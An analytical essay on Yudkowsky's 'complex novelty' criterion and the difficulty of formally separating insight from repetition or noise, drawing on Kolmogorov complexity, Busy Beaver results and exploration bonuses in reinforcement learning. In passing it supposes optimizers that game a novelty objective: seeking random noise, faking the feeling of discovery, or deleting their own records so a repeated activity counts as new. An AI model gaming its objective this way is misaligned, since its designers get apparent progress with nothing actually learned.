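# Complex novelty as a test for telling insight from repetition in an AI optimizer

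## The problem and the concepts it needs

Complex novelty is novelty that contains a lesson, meaning something an agent can learn from an experience and has not already learned. The term comes from *Complex Novelty*, an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, published in December 2008. People easily distinguish complex novelty from repetition and randomness. Someone who spends a year listening to the same ten-second recording is repeating one experience. Someone who spends the year watching television static sees a picture that has never occurred before many times a second, but is no better off. Someone who spends the year learning the cello also repeats the same bow strokes thousands of times and plays many early notes more or less at random, but learns something from the experience.

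An artificial agent can tell insight from repetition only if its design includes a test for the difference. The question is whether anyone can specify that test precisely enough for a machine to apply.

Yudkowsky's essay on complex novelty belongs to a series from 2008 and 2009 on what a good and very long future would contain. *Fun Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the web forum that hosts the series, describes the subject as designing for fun in a future society. One of its questions is whether we would ever run out of fun. Yudkowsky's answer was that an activity goes stale when we stop learning from it, and that there is probably an enormous amount to learn.

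The question matters for AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals whose results people would want, because a powerful optimizer pursues its goal even when the goal is faulty. An optimizer here is an agent that picks the actions that score highest under a fixed rule, called its objective. The stock example of a faulty objective is one that counts paperclips. In the January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind much closer to human, whose objective includes almost all of human value and lacks only boredom. It finds "a single highly optimized experience" and replays it until the end of time. Another mind in the essay wants the feeling of discovery but does not care whether it discovers anything, so it arranges to have the feeling.

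Suppose the designers heed the warning and add a reward for novelty. The result then depends on how they define it. If "novel" means "has not occurred before", a random number generator is about the easiest source of reward, since practically every long random string is new. The optimizer would therefore fill the future with random noise. How much this matters depends on how powerful the optimizer is. A weak one wastes some computing time before its designers fix the definition. Yudkowsky had in mind an optimizer that controls everything within its reach, leaving nobody able to fix anything.

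An agent might also seek novelty without any such reward. Philosophers distinguish terminal value, which a thing has when an agent wants it for itself, from instrumental value, which it has when the agent wants it only because it helps to get something else. Novelty can have either kind of value. A paperclip maximizer, for example, values it instrumentally, and will run experiments for as long as it expects them to yield more paperclips. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that most possible optimizers would explore only as much as was useful for their goals, and then keep using the best option they had found. If he is right, designers who want an optimizer to keep seeking novelty after it stops being useful have to define novelty and include it in the objective from the start.

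### Prediction, compression and the bit

A test for learning needs a measure of what the agent already knows, and the usual one is based on prediction. The predictor is the part of an agent that models its observations and improves with experience. Before each observation, it assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If it assigned probability P(x) to the observation x that follows, the surprisal of x is log₂(1/P(x)), measured in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of surprisal, an event with probability 1/1,024 has ten, and an event given probability 1 has none.

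Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the average surprisal of a source for a predictor that knows the source's true probabilities:

H(X) = Σ P(x) log 1/P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads only 11% of the time has an entropy of about half a bit per toss, because guessing tails is usually right.

The bit is also the unit of file size, and the two uses agree. Arithmetic coding connects them, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains this technique step by step. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece for each possible first symbol, making each piece as wide as the probability the predictor gives that symbol. It keeps the piece for the actual first symbol, divides that piece in the same way for the next symbol, and continues to the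 end of the text. The width of the final interval, w, is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to the symbols in the text. The code for the whole text is a binary number that identifies this interval, which takes about log 1/w digits. The length of the compressed text is therefore the sum of its symbols' surprisals, to within a bit or two. A decoder with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly.

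This makes prediction and compression the same task. A predictor that gives 99% probability to the correct bit every time needs about 0.0145 bits to encode each one, so it compresses 1,000 bits of data to about 15. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) makes the same calculation for language models and concludes that how well they compress depends almost entirely on how well they predict. One can also turn any compressor into a predictor by treating a text that compresses to L bits as having probability 2^(−L), so that continuations that compress well count as likely.

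Delétang and colleagues tested this on real files. Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The specialized formats PNG (for images) and FLAC (for audio) compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%. Nothing they tried compressed random data. The common compressor gzip left it at 100.0% of its original size, and the language model Llama 2 enlarged it slightly, to 103.2%.

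The good compression figures leave out the size of the model. Llama 2 compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but the compressed file and the model's seven billion parameters together are about fourteen times as large as the original. Measuring how much information a single file holds therefore requires counting the program that decodes it as well.

### Three strings of 1,000 bits

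The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. It is a property of the individual string, whereas entropy is a property of a source. Under a fair-coin model, every 1,000-bit string has a surprisal of exactly 1,000 bits, whether it looks random or repeats 01 throughout. Kolmogorov complexity distinguishes these two cases, so it looks like a promising way to separate the interesting from the dull.

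One string is 0101…, the pair 01 five hundred times over. Another records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin.

The remaining string comes from a cellular automaton, a row of black or white cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 110, each cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its two neighbors. The cell becomes black unless all three cells have the same color or only the left neighbor is black. Three cells can have eight combinations of colors, so eight bits specify the whole rule. With black written as 1 and white as 0, MathWorld's *Rule 110* lists the rows that grow from a single black cell as 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and so on, each one cell longer than the last. The first 44 rows, joined end to end, give 990 bits, and the first ten cells of the next row bring the string to 1,000.

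The automaton string is the one that contains something to discover. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram describes how the pattern develops over many steps. It has a background of small white triangles that repeats every 7 steps, diagonal stripes at intervals of exactly 80 steps, and a much less regular region on the right. That region produces localized structures, some stationary and some moving, which have complicated effects when they meet. In his caption for the first 150 steps, Wolfram calls the behavior "neither highly regular nor completely random". A student of this pattern could find the triangles first, then the stripes, then how the moving structures behave, and perhaps eventually the rule.

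Now for the complexities. The alternating string has a very short program, something like "print 01 five hundred times".

For the coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the counting argument for strings of any length. There are fewer than 2^980 programs shorter than 980 bits, each outputs at most one string, and there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits. So fewer than one string in 2^20, about one in a million, has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

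The automaton string again has a short program. It contains the eight bits of the rule, one black cell to start from, a loop, and the number 1,000 as the stopping point.

"Short" needs some care here. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in an ordinary language the loop for rule 110 might take a hundred characters, which is already 800 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a change of language shifts K by at most a constant, the size of a translator between the two, and that the theory therefore makes meaningful statements only about strings of growing length. So let the strings grow to a million bits. The programs for the alternating string and the automaton string stay as they are except for the number that says when to stop, which takes 20 binary digits where it took 10. The program for the coin flips grows by some 999,000 bits. (A million bits also covers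 about 1,400 rows of the automaton, enough for Wolfram's stripes and moving structures to appear, which 44 rows are not.)

Kolmogorov complexity thus puts the coin flips at the top and the other two strings at the bottom. An optimizer that sought high complexity would collect noise, and one that sought low complexity would have no reason to prefer rule 110 to 0101. Aiming for the middle does not help either, because 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 11% of the time have a complexity of roughly 500 bits, yet there is nothing to learn from them except the bias. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that every bit of a string of fair coin flips is information, and that with overwhelming probability all of it is meaningless. K measures how much there is to describe rather than how much there is to understand. Several later measures try to address this failure, including logical depth, which uses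 the running time of a short program instead of its length.

K is also impractical as a test because no program can compute it. If one could, another program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. This search program would consist of a fixed part plus roughly 40 bits to encode the number one million, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. (If the fixed part is too long, a larger number works, because the encoding grows only with the number's logarithm.) But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so the assumption that a program can compute K leads to a contradiction.

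Compression can still give an upper bound on K. If a compressor shortens a string, then a shorter description exists, but a failure to shorten it proves very little. An agent that found the automaton string without knowing its origin, and could not compress it, would not be justified in concluding that the string came from coin flips.

### What a test has to do

A usable test must meet three requirements. It must reject repetition, or the optimizer will settle on one experience and replay it. It must reject noise, or the optimizer will seek out the output of a random number generator. It must also accept whatever the agent can still learn, because a test that rejected everything would meet the first two requirements.

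Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show all three cases in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, where they trained language models on automata with 64 cells. Each model received a random starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers tracked its loss, or average surprisal. With rule 15, whose behavior is periodic, the loss fell at once to its lowest level and stayed there. With rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, the loss never fell. With rule 54, which mixes order and disorder much as rule 110 does, the loss kept falling slowly throughout training.

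Kolmogorov complexity does not distinguish the three sets of data because, given the starting rows, the same short program generates all of them, with only the eight bits in its rule table changed. Rule 30 is as deterministic as the other rules, and a learner that worked it out and ran it for 48 steps would predict every cell. The models did not manage this, so the Rule 30 data was effectively random to them.

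The word "still" in the last demand causes the most difficulty because it makes the verdict depend on the state of a particular learner. Once a model has learned everything it can from rule 54, new rows from rule 54 count as repetition, even though nothing about the rows has changed.

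## The original criterion: an activity is novel while it still teaches

Yudkowsky opens *Complex Novelty* with a passage from Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Permutation City*. The character Peer is a mind running on a computer, with no work he has to do and no natural end to his life. He is carving table legs. He has made 162,329 so far and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he wrote over three hundred comic operas, studied the brain for sixty-seven years, and contributed several important results to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. His exoself, a part of his software, gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and each one engrosses him while it lasts.

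Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, even though Peer is having a wonderful time, because Peer learns nothing from leg number 162,329 that he had not already learned from the 162,328 before it. Yudkowsky could see himself carving one leg, if there was something non-obvious to learn from it. Under his criterion, the first leg can count as complex novelty, but leg 162,329 cannot. Peer's satisfaction does not count. This is important for an artificial agent because it could set its own satisfaction to any level.

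A commenter on the essay objected that Peer carves table legs because his exoself happened to pick that activity, not because he has run out of better things to do. That seems right about the novel, but Yudkowsky's larger question, whether better things to do could run out, doesn't depend on Egan's story.

### What the Rubik's Cube uses up

Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can learn a lot from solving one. They discover operators, which are sequences of turns that swap a few pieces and leave almost everything else in place. They learn to watch for side effects. They also meet parity, the distinction between an odd and an even number of swaps, which explains why no sequence of turns can exchange just two pieces. (Yudkowsky spent months on a Cube as a child before finding out that someone had taken it apart and put it back together in an impossible position.)

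The second scrambled Cube may still be hard, but most of those ideas are no longer new. A 4×4×4 Cube adds a little. Yudkowsky had not tried the four-dimensional version, but doubted that it would teach anything as fundamental as parity.

He concludes that learning is fun but leaves less fun to be had later. An insight makes later problems easier and so less fun, and a deep insight does this to many of them. This seems to imply that more intelligent agents should get bored sooner, because they generalize faster. By that reasoning, Peer would do best to make himself so unintelligent that every table leg was a new challenge.

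Yudkowsky answers that a chimpanzee gets nothing out of a Rubik's Cube. Worthwhile problems lie between the trivial and the impossible, and learning moves both borders. Solving the Cube makes the next Cube easy, but it also brings group theory within reach. Whether an agent's supply of worthwhile problems grows or shrinks depends on which border moves faster. Yudkowsky thinks the border with the impossible does, because humans have more ways to have fun than chimpanzees do. His evidence is a comparison of two species, which he presents as an impression.

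### Counting the problems

Yudkowsky then tries to estimate how many worthwhile problems there are. A mind that can represent problems up to N bits long can represent roughly 2^N of them. Even if the number of worthwhile ones grows far more slowly, as N², he says that this would still be "way more fun than you can handle".

How long the worthwhile problems last depends on N. With N = 100 there are 10,000 of them, and a mind that solved one a day would finish in 27 years. With N = 10^12 bits, about the capacity of a small hard drive, there are 10^24, and solving one per second would take about two million times the present age of the universe.

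The arithmetic is fine, but the N² is an assumption. Yudkowsky chose it because it sounded absurdly low, and nothing in the essay rules out a lower rate. The figure 2^N limits how many problems there are but doesn't measure how many are worth solving. Yudkowsky also counts problems when he ought to count lessons, since by his own account many problems contain the same lesson. If the number of distinct lessons grew only as the base-2 logarithm of N, the mind with a million million bits would have about 40 lessons.

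He considers the possibility that the deep insights run out, then the shallow ones, until only trivia remain. He replies that any list of known insights must be finite, and that nobody is entitled to declare it complete. Both points are true, but they are not evidence that more insights remain to be found.

### The Busy Beaver argument

Yudkowsky looks for such evidence in the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a simple computer with a head that moves along an endless tape. At each step, it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Some machines eventually halt, and others run forever. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find S(n), the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting when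 it starts on a blank tape.

No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any given n-state machine halts, because a machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this.

Suppose a mathematician has collected a finite number of reliable methods for telling whether machines halt. A single program could apply them all in turn. If the methods together settled every machine, that program would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so there is at least one machine they can't settle. The mathematician can find a new method for that machine and add it, but there will then be another machine that the larger collection can't settle. Yudkowsky sees here something like "an infinite sequence of learnable deep insights", none of them reducible to the earlier ones. He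 calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

The theorem supports "infinite" and "not reducible", but not "learnable" or "deep". On learnability, Yudkowsky says an observer with unlimited time would eventually see the champion for each n halt, though without ever being certain that it was the champion. But a short program that ran all the machines side by side would also reach the point where each champion halts, without any insight. Proof has limits too. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, nobody can prove the value of S(748) within ZF, even with unlimited time.

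We can now check depth against data. When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians had proved only the first four Busy Beaver values (1, 6, 21 and 107). They believed the fifth was 47,176,870, and Blanchard and colleagues have since proved it. There are 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the table of a five-state machine, but most differ only in the names of the states or in entries the machine never reaches. That left 181,385,789 machines to examine, and general methods settled all but 13 of them.

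Yudkowsky had written that the growth of the Busy Beaver function seemed to show that each new Turing machine behaves in a new and interesting way. Read literally, that is wrong. If a machine teaches something new only when it needs its own proof, about one five-state machine in fourteen million did so, and the rest were repetition.

But one of the 13, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop, and another counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) is entirely about a machine that no one had managed to classify.

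These exceptions also become more numerous as states are added. A program from 2003 left no four-state machine undecided. At five states there were 13 exceptions, and at six, Blanchard and colleagues counted about 2,000 individual proofs, with some 1,200 machines still undecided. Some of these proofs may share ideas, but the counts are better evidence for a growing supply of ideas than anything Yudkowsky had in 2008.

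The sixth value is still unknown. Yudkowsky gave a lower bound of about 2.5 × 10^2879. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the lower bound since June 2025 has been a tower of exponents, 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on. The height of this tower is a second tower, and the height of the second is a third tower about eight tens high. On October 30, 2026, 1,303 machines were still undecided, or 608 if equivalent ones are counted once.

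One of them, Antihydra, may remain unsolved for a long time. It starts from 8 and repeatedly applies a rule. If the number is even, it multiplies it by 3/2; if it is odd, it triples it, subtracts 1 and halves the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of that at less than one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody knows how to prove that it never happens. Yudkowsky allowed for problems so hard that one learns little even from failing at them, and nobody can yet say whether Antihydra is one.

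### An earlier definition and a later one

Yudkowsky had tried to define fun before, in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a page he has since marked as obsolete. There he proposed that solving complex novel problems that break down into subproblems and sub-subproblems is sufficient for fun, though other kinds of fun might exist. The agent should also care about the subproblems and be rewarded for solving them as well as for the final solution, but only where they come from a set so large that the patterns it meets are almost always new.

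The 2002 version describes the problem, while the 2008 criterion describes what happens to the learner. The change helps with the second Rubik's Cube, which has as many subproblems as the first. The 2002 text excludes it only through the word "novel", which the 2008 essay explains. Yudkowsky also became more cautious about how fast the space of fun grows with intelligence. In 2002 he thought it grew exponentially, though he admitted he lacked the mathematics to show it. By 2008 he argued that N² would be enough.

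*Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) attempts something more formal. It defines a function that takes a mind and a string of information and returns true or false. For the result to be true, the mind must be able to turn the string efficiently into knowledge. It must also either have never done so with that string before ("novelty fun") or find the process fun, whether or not it has done so before ("process fun"). A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual routine has novelty fun. Euler had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, a fact known since Euclid. Washing the dishes provides neither kind of fun.

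Making the mind an input is a good idea, but both conditions are too easy to meet. No two table legs have quite the same grain, so each one yields a new string. And a mind that has rewired itself to enjoy carving meets the second condition by definition. Ziesche and Yampolskiy accept this consequence, writing that even uninterrupted dishwashing would be continuous fun for a suitably altered mind. They also concede that they cannot prove that their function returns true infinitely often. An infinite supply of strings does not guarantee that it does, just as 2^N problems do not guarantee N² good ones.

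### Objections to learning as the standard

Several commenters defended the table legs. One imagined that Peer has a complete theory of them until the 89,402nd, when he finds something crawling in the wood and has to rethink everything. The criterion counts that leg as novel because it teaches him something. But Peer cannot know this in advance. An agent choosing what to do next has to estimate how much each activity is likely to teach it, and 89,401 uneventful legs are a reason to expect little from the next one.

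Another commenter gave the point a mathematical form. Suppose an agent is unsure which hypothesis t is true, and each hypothesis gives an observation x the probability P(x|t). Once the agent has seen x, its probability of seeing x again is

P(x) + Var[P(x|t)] / P(x)

where the variance is taken over the agent's current beliefs about t. The second term is zero only if every hypothesis still in play gives x the same probability. Otherwise the agent has learned something, however often it has repeated the experience.

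However, the amount learned becomes tiny. If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely at the start, getting heads on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the next from 1/2 to 2/3. After 162,328 tosses, half of them heads, one more head raises it by about 0.000003. If "still teaches" means "teaches anything", an agent could toss coins forever without being bored. The criterion needs a threshold, or a comparison with what else the agent could be learning, and Yudkowsky gives neither.

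One commenter argued that a carver can always find the work challenging, because perfection is impossible in the physical world and can be pursued forever. This fits the criterion as long as the carver is improving, because improving is learning, as it is for the cellist who repeats the same bow strokes. The commenter also held that even a perfect carver would have to keep carving to confirm that the skill was still perfect, but as in the coin example, each flawless leg would add less assurance than the last. In any case, Peer looks forward to reaching a round number of legs, and nothing in Egan's passage suggests that the legs are getting better.

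The more serious objection is that learning may not be the point. One commenter accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between fun and insight, which are different even though insights can be fun. The commenter argued that people study the brain to cure diseases and that a champion sprinter has achieved something without many insights, and asked what use it would be to know the 254th Busy Beaver number. Another commenter asked whether Yudkowsky would refuse to carve even the four legs he needed for a table.

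Yudkowsky partly anticipated this objection. He wrote that Peer was doing more than one thing wrong, and that the essay dealt with only one dimension of fun, how much novelty there is to be had. This suggests that learning is one ingredient of a good life among several. That answers the objection if the requirement applies to a life as a whole, which can include plenty of whittling as long as it also includes discoveries. But if every activity has to teach something, there is still no reason to finish carving a table's legs after learning how. The difference matters for an AI because an optimizer rewarded only for lessons has no reason to finish anything once it has understood how.

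The economist Robin Hanson doubted that people want lessons. Commenting on a later Yudkowsky essay about boredom, he asked whether this was "the Eliezer concept of boring" and not the human one. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning by the same approach year after year, and that when they want something new, such as a car every year, they want it for the status.

Yudkowsky replied by asking whether these people eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. He said their lives look repetitive because Hanson was viewing them from far away. This is a good answer to the claim that people are content with exact repetition, but it does not refute Hanson's main point, because a different dinner rarely teaches anyone much. Yudkowsky has a better defense in the later essay, where he says that human boredom probably does not work by his criterion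 at present and that he is describing how it ought to work in the long run. The criterion is therefore a proposal about what to value, so facts about contented people cannot refute it, though they do weaken any claim that it captures what humans already want.

### Three undefined words

Hanson and Yudkowsky considered the same lives but disagreed about whether one year was the same as the next. The criterion depends on such judgments, and Yudkowsky does not explain how to make them. He treats two table legs as the same despite differences in the grain of the wood, and two Rubik's Cubes as nearly the same despite their different scrambles. An artificial agent would need a rule for deciding which differences to ignore.

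"Teach" is no clearer. It could mean any change in the agent's beliefs, in which case the coin would always count as teaching, or only a change that improves the agent's predictions or skill. It is also unclear whether relearning something the agent has forgotten counts. One commenter wasn't worried about running out of fun because he could always delete some memories and start again.

Yudkowsky says that an insight makes future problems less difficult, and that it is deep if it applies to many of them. He does not say which problems count, or how to compare one deep insight with a thousand shallow ones. Without such a comparison, an agent could collect products of large numbers, since each is a truth it did not know before and there is always another.

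## Deciding when two activities are the same

Someone who plays one level of *Super Mario Brothers* until the end of time is repeating himself, even if the pixels are a slightly different color each time. Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom* calls this "the same damn thing, over and over and over again".

Any test for repetition therefore needs a level of description. The game never repeats when described pixel by pixel, and the same is true of anything described in enough detail. A general enough description makes everything count as repetition, because the cellist and the carver both move their arms and obey the laws of physics. Whether a year of someone's life counts as new depends on how detailed the agent's description is.

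### Repetitions that nobody minds

Some activities are clearly repetitive at any reasonable level of description, yet people don't want to become bored with them. Yudkowsky's examples include breathing, cell division and, for a mind that runs on a computer, the switching of transistors. None of these teaches anything, so they would all fail his 2008 criterion.

Changing one's beliefs to fit the evidence is also repetitive. Yudkowsky imagines someone who is working out the laws of physics, grows tired of following the same procedure, and decides to believe anything posted on the forum 4chan instead.

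He also imagines a sentient version of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. At first it can't see its own code. It meets new opponents, reaches new positions and invents new strategies, and it is never bored. Then it gains the ability to watch itself run. It sees that in every game it has ever played, the same routine evaluates a position, sorts the possible lines of play, extends the best one by a move and starts again. The games haven't changed, but the program now describes them at another level.

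Yudkowsky has a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would bore him, because every new problem would be just one more to solve by being intelligent. He doesn't expect this to happen. He already knows in the abstract how learning works and still enjoys it, and a mind that can edit itself could exempt its own workings from boredom or stop perceiving them. A commenter's answer seems better to me, which is that the things intelligence discovers are in the world, not in the procedure for finding them.

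### The middle levels

Yudkowsky proposes that we seek novelty at the middle levels and exempt the lowest and the highest. An activity is low-level if it has so few variations that nobody could avoid repeating it and more interesting activities depend on it. It is high-level if it can stay constant while leaving an immense range of particular things to do and is part of the agent's identity or values. Examples of high-level activities are thinking and caring about sentient minds rather than paperclips.

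Peer's carving seems to count as high-level under Yudkowsky's conditions, although Yudkowsky would surely place it in the middle. The range of possible table legs is immense, and Peer's exoself makes carving the center of his life for as long as the vocation lasts.

The essay also doesn't say who sets the levels. Designers who set them in advance would have to classify every activity, including those nobody has thought of yet. An agent that set its own levels could change them later. If it were allowed to exempt its own code from boredom, it would need another rule to stop it from exempting the Mario level too, or from describing table legs by their grain so that each one counts as new.

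Several commenters thought the levels were unnecessary. One argued that people don't get bored with something that is only a means to something else, which is why Mario players don't tire of jumping. This single rule covers breathing, thinking and even driving, which is too complex to count as low-level. But assembly-line work is a means to a wage, and many people find it very boring. The rule is even less useful for an optimizer such as a paperclip maximizer, because everything it does is a means to paperclips, so nothing it did could count as boring.

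The same commenter suggested that people may get bored only with what they do consciously. This fits the chess program, which did not get bored until it looked at its code. But if so, an agent could avoid boredom by not looking at what it does. If "unconscious" means that the predictor receives no record of the activity, an agent could replay one level forever without getting bored by deleting the record each time.

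### The ugly duckling theorem

An agent cannot replace levels with a count of all the features two activities share. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling because, by such a count, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out the proof and its consequences.

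Suppose there are four activities: playing a game in the morning, playing it in the evening, practicing the cello in the morning, and practicing it in the evening. A predicate is anything that is either true or false of each activity, and predicates that are true of exactly the same activities count as one. Four yes-or-no choices, one for each activity, therefore determine a predicate, so there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates. If a predicate is true of both activities in a pair, only the choices for the other two remain open, so every pair shares exactly 2² = 4 predicates.

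| Pair | Predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| Game in the morning, game in the evening | "is the game"; "is the game or in the morning"; "is the game or in the evening"; "is the game or the cello" |
| Game in the morning, cello in the evening | "is the game in the morning or the cello in the evening"; "is the game or in the evening"; "is the cello or in the morning"; "is the game or the cello" |

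Four more predicates are true only of the first activity in a pair, and four are true only of the second, so each pair shares a third of the predicates that are true of either member. With n objects there are 2ⁿ predicates, and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them, which is still a third of those true of either member.

The predicate "is the game in the morning or the cello in the evening" can't be excluded just for being contrived, because whether it is contrived depends on which words are basic in the language. Suppose a timetable puts the game in the morning and the cello in the evening, and a language has the basic words "scheduled" and "morning". In that language, the game in the morning and the cello in the evening are alike in being scheduled. The game in the morning and the game in the evening have no basic feature in common, since the first is scheduled and in the morning and the second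 is neither. "Is the game" becomes the contrived predicate, meaning "scheduled and in the morning, or unscheduled and in the evening". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated his theorem as one example of a relativity that comes from logic and language.

Blumson considers whether admitting fewer predicates as genuine properties would help. Removing the one predicate of the 16 that is true of nothing still leaves each pair of activities sharing four. Keeping only the most specific predicates, each true of one activity, leaves every pair with nothing in common. The philosopher David Armstrong admits properties joined by "and" but not those formed with "or" or "not". Blumson shows that this leaves each thing with at most one property, so no two different things share any.

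Blumson concludes that some properties must weigh more than others. On his account, joining two properties with "and" never lowers the weight, and joining them with "or" never raises it. That rule does not favor "is the game" over "is scheduled", because each is true of exactly two of the four activities and each is an "or" of two more specific properties. Blumson leaves open whether the deciding factor is how natural a property is, as David Lewis held, or how important it is to whoever is comparing, as Nelson Goodman held. An agent might discover the weights by studying the world if Lewis is right, but if Goodman is right, they depend on the agent's interests, which its designers have to supply.

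*Respects for Similarity*, a psychology paper, argues that people's judgments of similarity are often quite flexible, but that the process of comparing two things systematically fixes which respects count. An artificial agent needs some process that does the same.

### Counting visits

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect rewards. When rewards are rare, engineers often add a bonus for novelty, and the simplest method is to count the agent's visits to each state. In *#Exploration* (2016), Tang, Houthooft and colleagues used a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state and β scales the bonus.

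Counting raw states gives equal weight to every detail, so one changing detail can make the counts useless. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested NovelD, a method that gives a bonus only for the first visit to a state in each episode. The tasks were based on the dungeon game NetHack. NovelD performed poorly because the observations included a counter of elapsed time, which made every observation new. When the researchers counted only the agent's position, the method did very well at navigation but failed every task that required a skill. Counting only the game's text messages had roughly the opposite effect.

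Tang and colleagues made their counts coarser by giving each state a short code and counting the codes. To compute a code of k bits, they drew k random directions and recorded which side of each the state fell on. A larger k separates more states, so k sets the level of description. No setting or preprocessing suited every game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, codes computed from raw pixels scored 0, while codes computed from average colors in large squares scored 238. In *Solaris*, the averaged version scored 1,201, compared with 2,897 for raw pixels and 2,758 for an agent with no bonus.

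### Distance in a chosen space

Novelty can also be a matter of distance. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, developed novelty search, which evolves a population of neural networks and lets those that behave most unusually reproduce. The novelty of a network x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbors in the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries:

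ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbors. The experimenter chooses what to measure. For networks steering a simulated robot through a maze, Lehman and Stanley used only the robot's final position, so two robots that reached the same corner by different routes counted as the same.

On a hard maze full of misleading dead ends, novelty search evolved a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while selecting the robots that finished closest to the goal succeeded in three. But when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. The robots could wander into the empty space outside and keep finding new places to stop without learning anything about mazes. Both experiments used the same distance measure. With the walls in place, a robot had to learn to get around them to reach somewhere new, so ending up somewhere different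 happened to coincide with learning.

They also varied how much the measure ignored. Recording the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a grid of 16 squares, and treating all positions in a square as the same, made the search about three times slower, but it still found solutions. When each robot was described only by its distance from the goal, the search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. That description merges places on opposite sides of the maze, so a dead end can count as the same as a place on the way to the goal. Which behaviors a measure merges therefore matters more than how many it merges. To know which ones are safe to merge, the designer needs some idea of where they lead.

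Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, tried to learn this from experience. They described each robot by how often it took each action in each situation. After a set of training mazes, one of their methods gave more weight to the features that most distinguished successful robots from those the search started with. The learned weights beat hand-chosen ones on new mazes of the same kind. But the method needs a definition of success, which an agent that seeks novelty for its own sake doesn't have.

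### Learned representations

Henaff and colleagues took their weights from what the agent can control. They trained a network φ to turn each observation into a list of numbers from which a second network could tell which action the agent had taken between one observation and the next. The clock advances whatever the agent does, so φ has no reason to keep it. The bonus for a state s is

b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s)

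where C summarizes the directions in which the φ values of earlier states in the episode lie. A state in a direction the agent has hardly visited earns a large bonus. If φ merely gave each state its own label, the bonus would be roughly one divided by the number of visits. This method had the best overall results on 16 NetHack-based tasks, and it did significantly worse when the researchers replaced φ with a random network.

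Focusing on what the agent can control is useful in a dungeon, but it is a poor guide to what is worth learning. Nobody's actions affect the orbits of the planets, so nothing would lead φ to represent them. The agent would therefore get no bonus for learning astronomy, but it could get one for arranging pebbles in new patterns.

Learned representations also change as the agent learns. Tang and colleagues tried computing their codes with a network that they kept training on new data, and had to keep the codes from drifting, because a familiar state whose code has changed looks like one the agent has never visited. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that NovelD and the method of Henaff and colleagues both score the current observation, but an agent that sees only part of its surroundings also needs to consider its history.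 For example, a locked door looks the same whether or not the agent has found the key.

### Compression as a measure of distance

Compression seems to avoid the choice of features altogether. If C(x) is the compressed size of a file x, and xy is x followed by y, the normalized compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

It is near 0 when knowing one file makes the other almost free to store, and near 1 when it doesn't help.

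In practice, the features that count depend on the compressor. Gzip looks for exact repeats within the previous 32 kilobytes. If every pixel of a game level changes shade, gzip may find few repeats, and the level can register as largely new. Gzip also misses exact copies if they are long enough. A random file of 100 kilobytes has a distance of nearly 1 from itself, because each repeat is 100 kilobytes back and out of range. Using Kolmogorov complexity for C would fix both problems, but no program can compute it. Even with Kolmogorov complexity, two separate recordings of static would be almost as far apart as two files can be.

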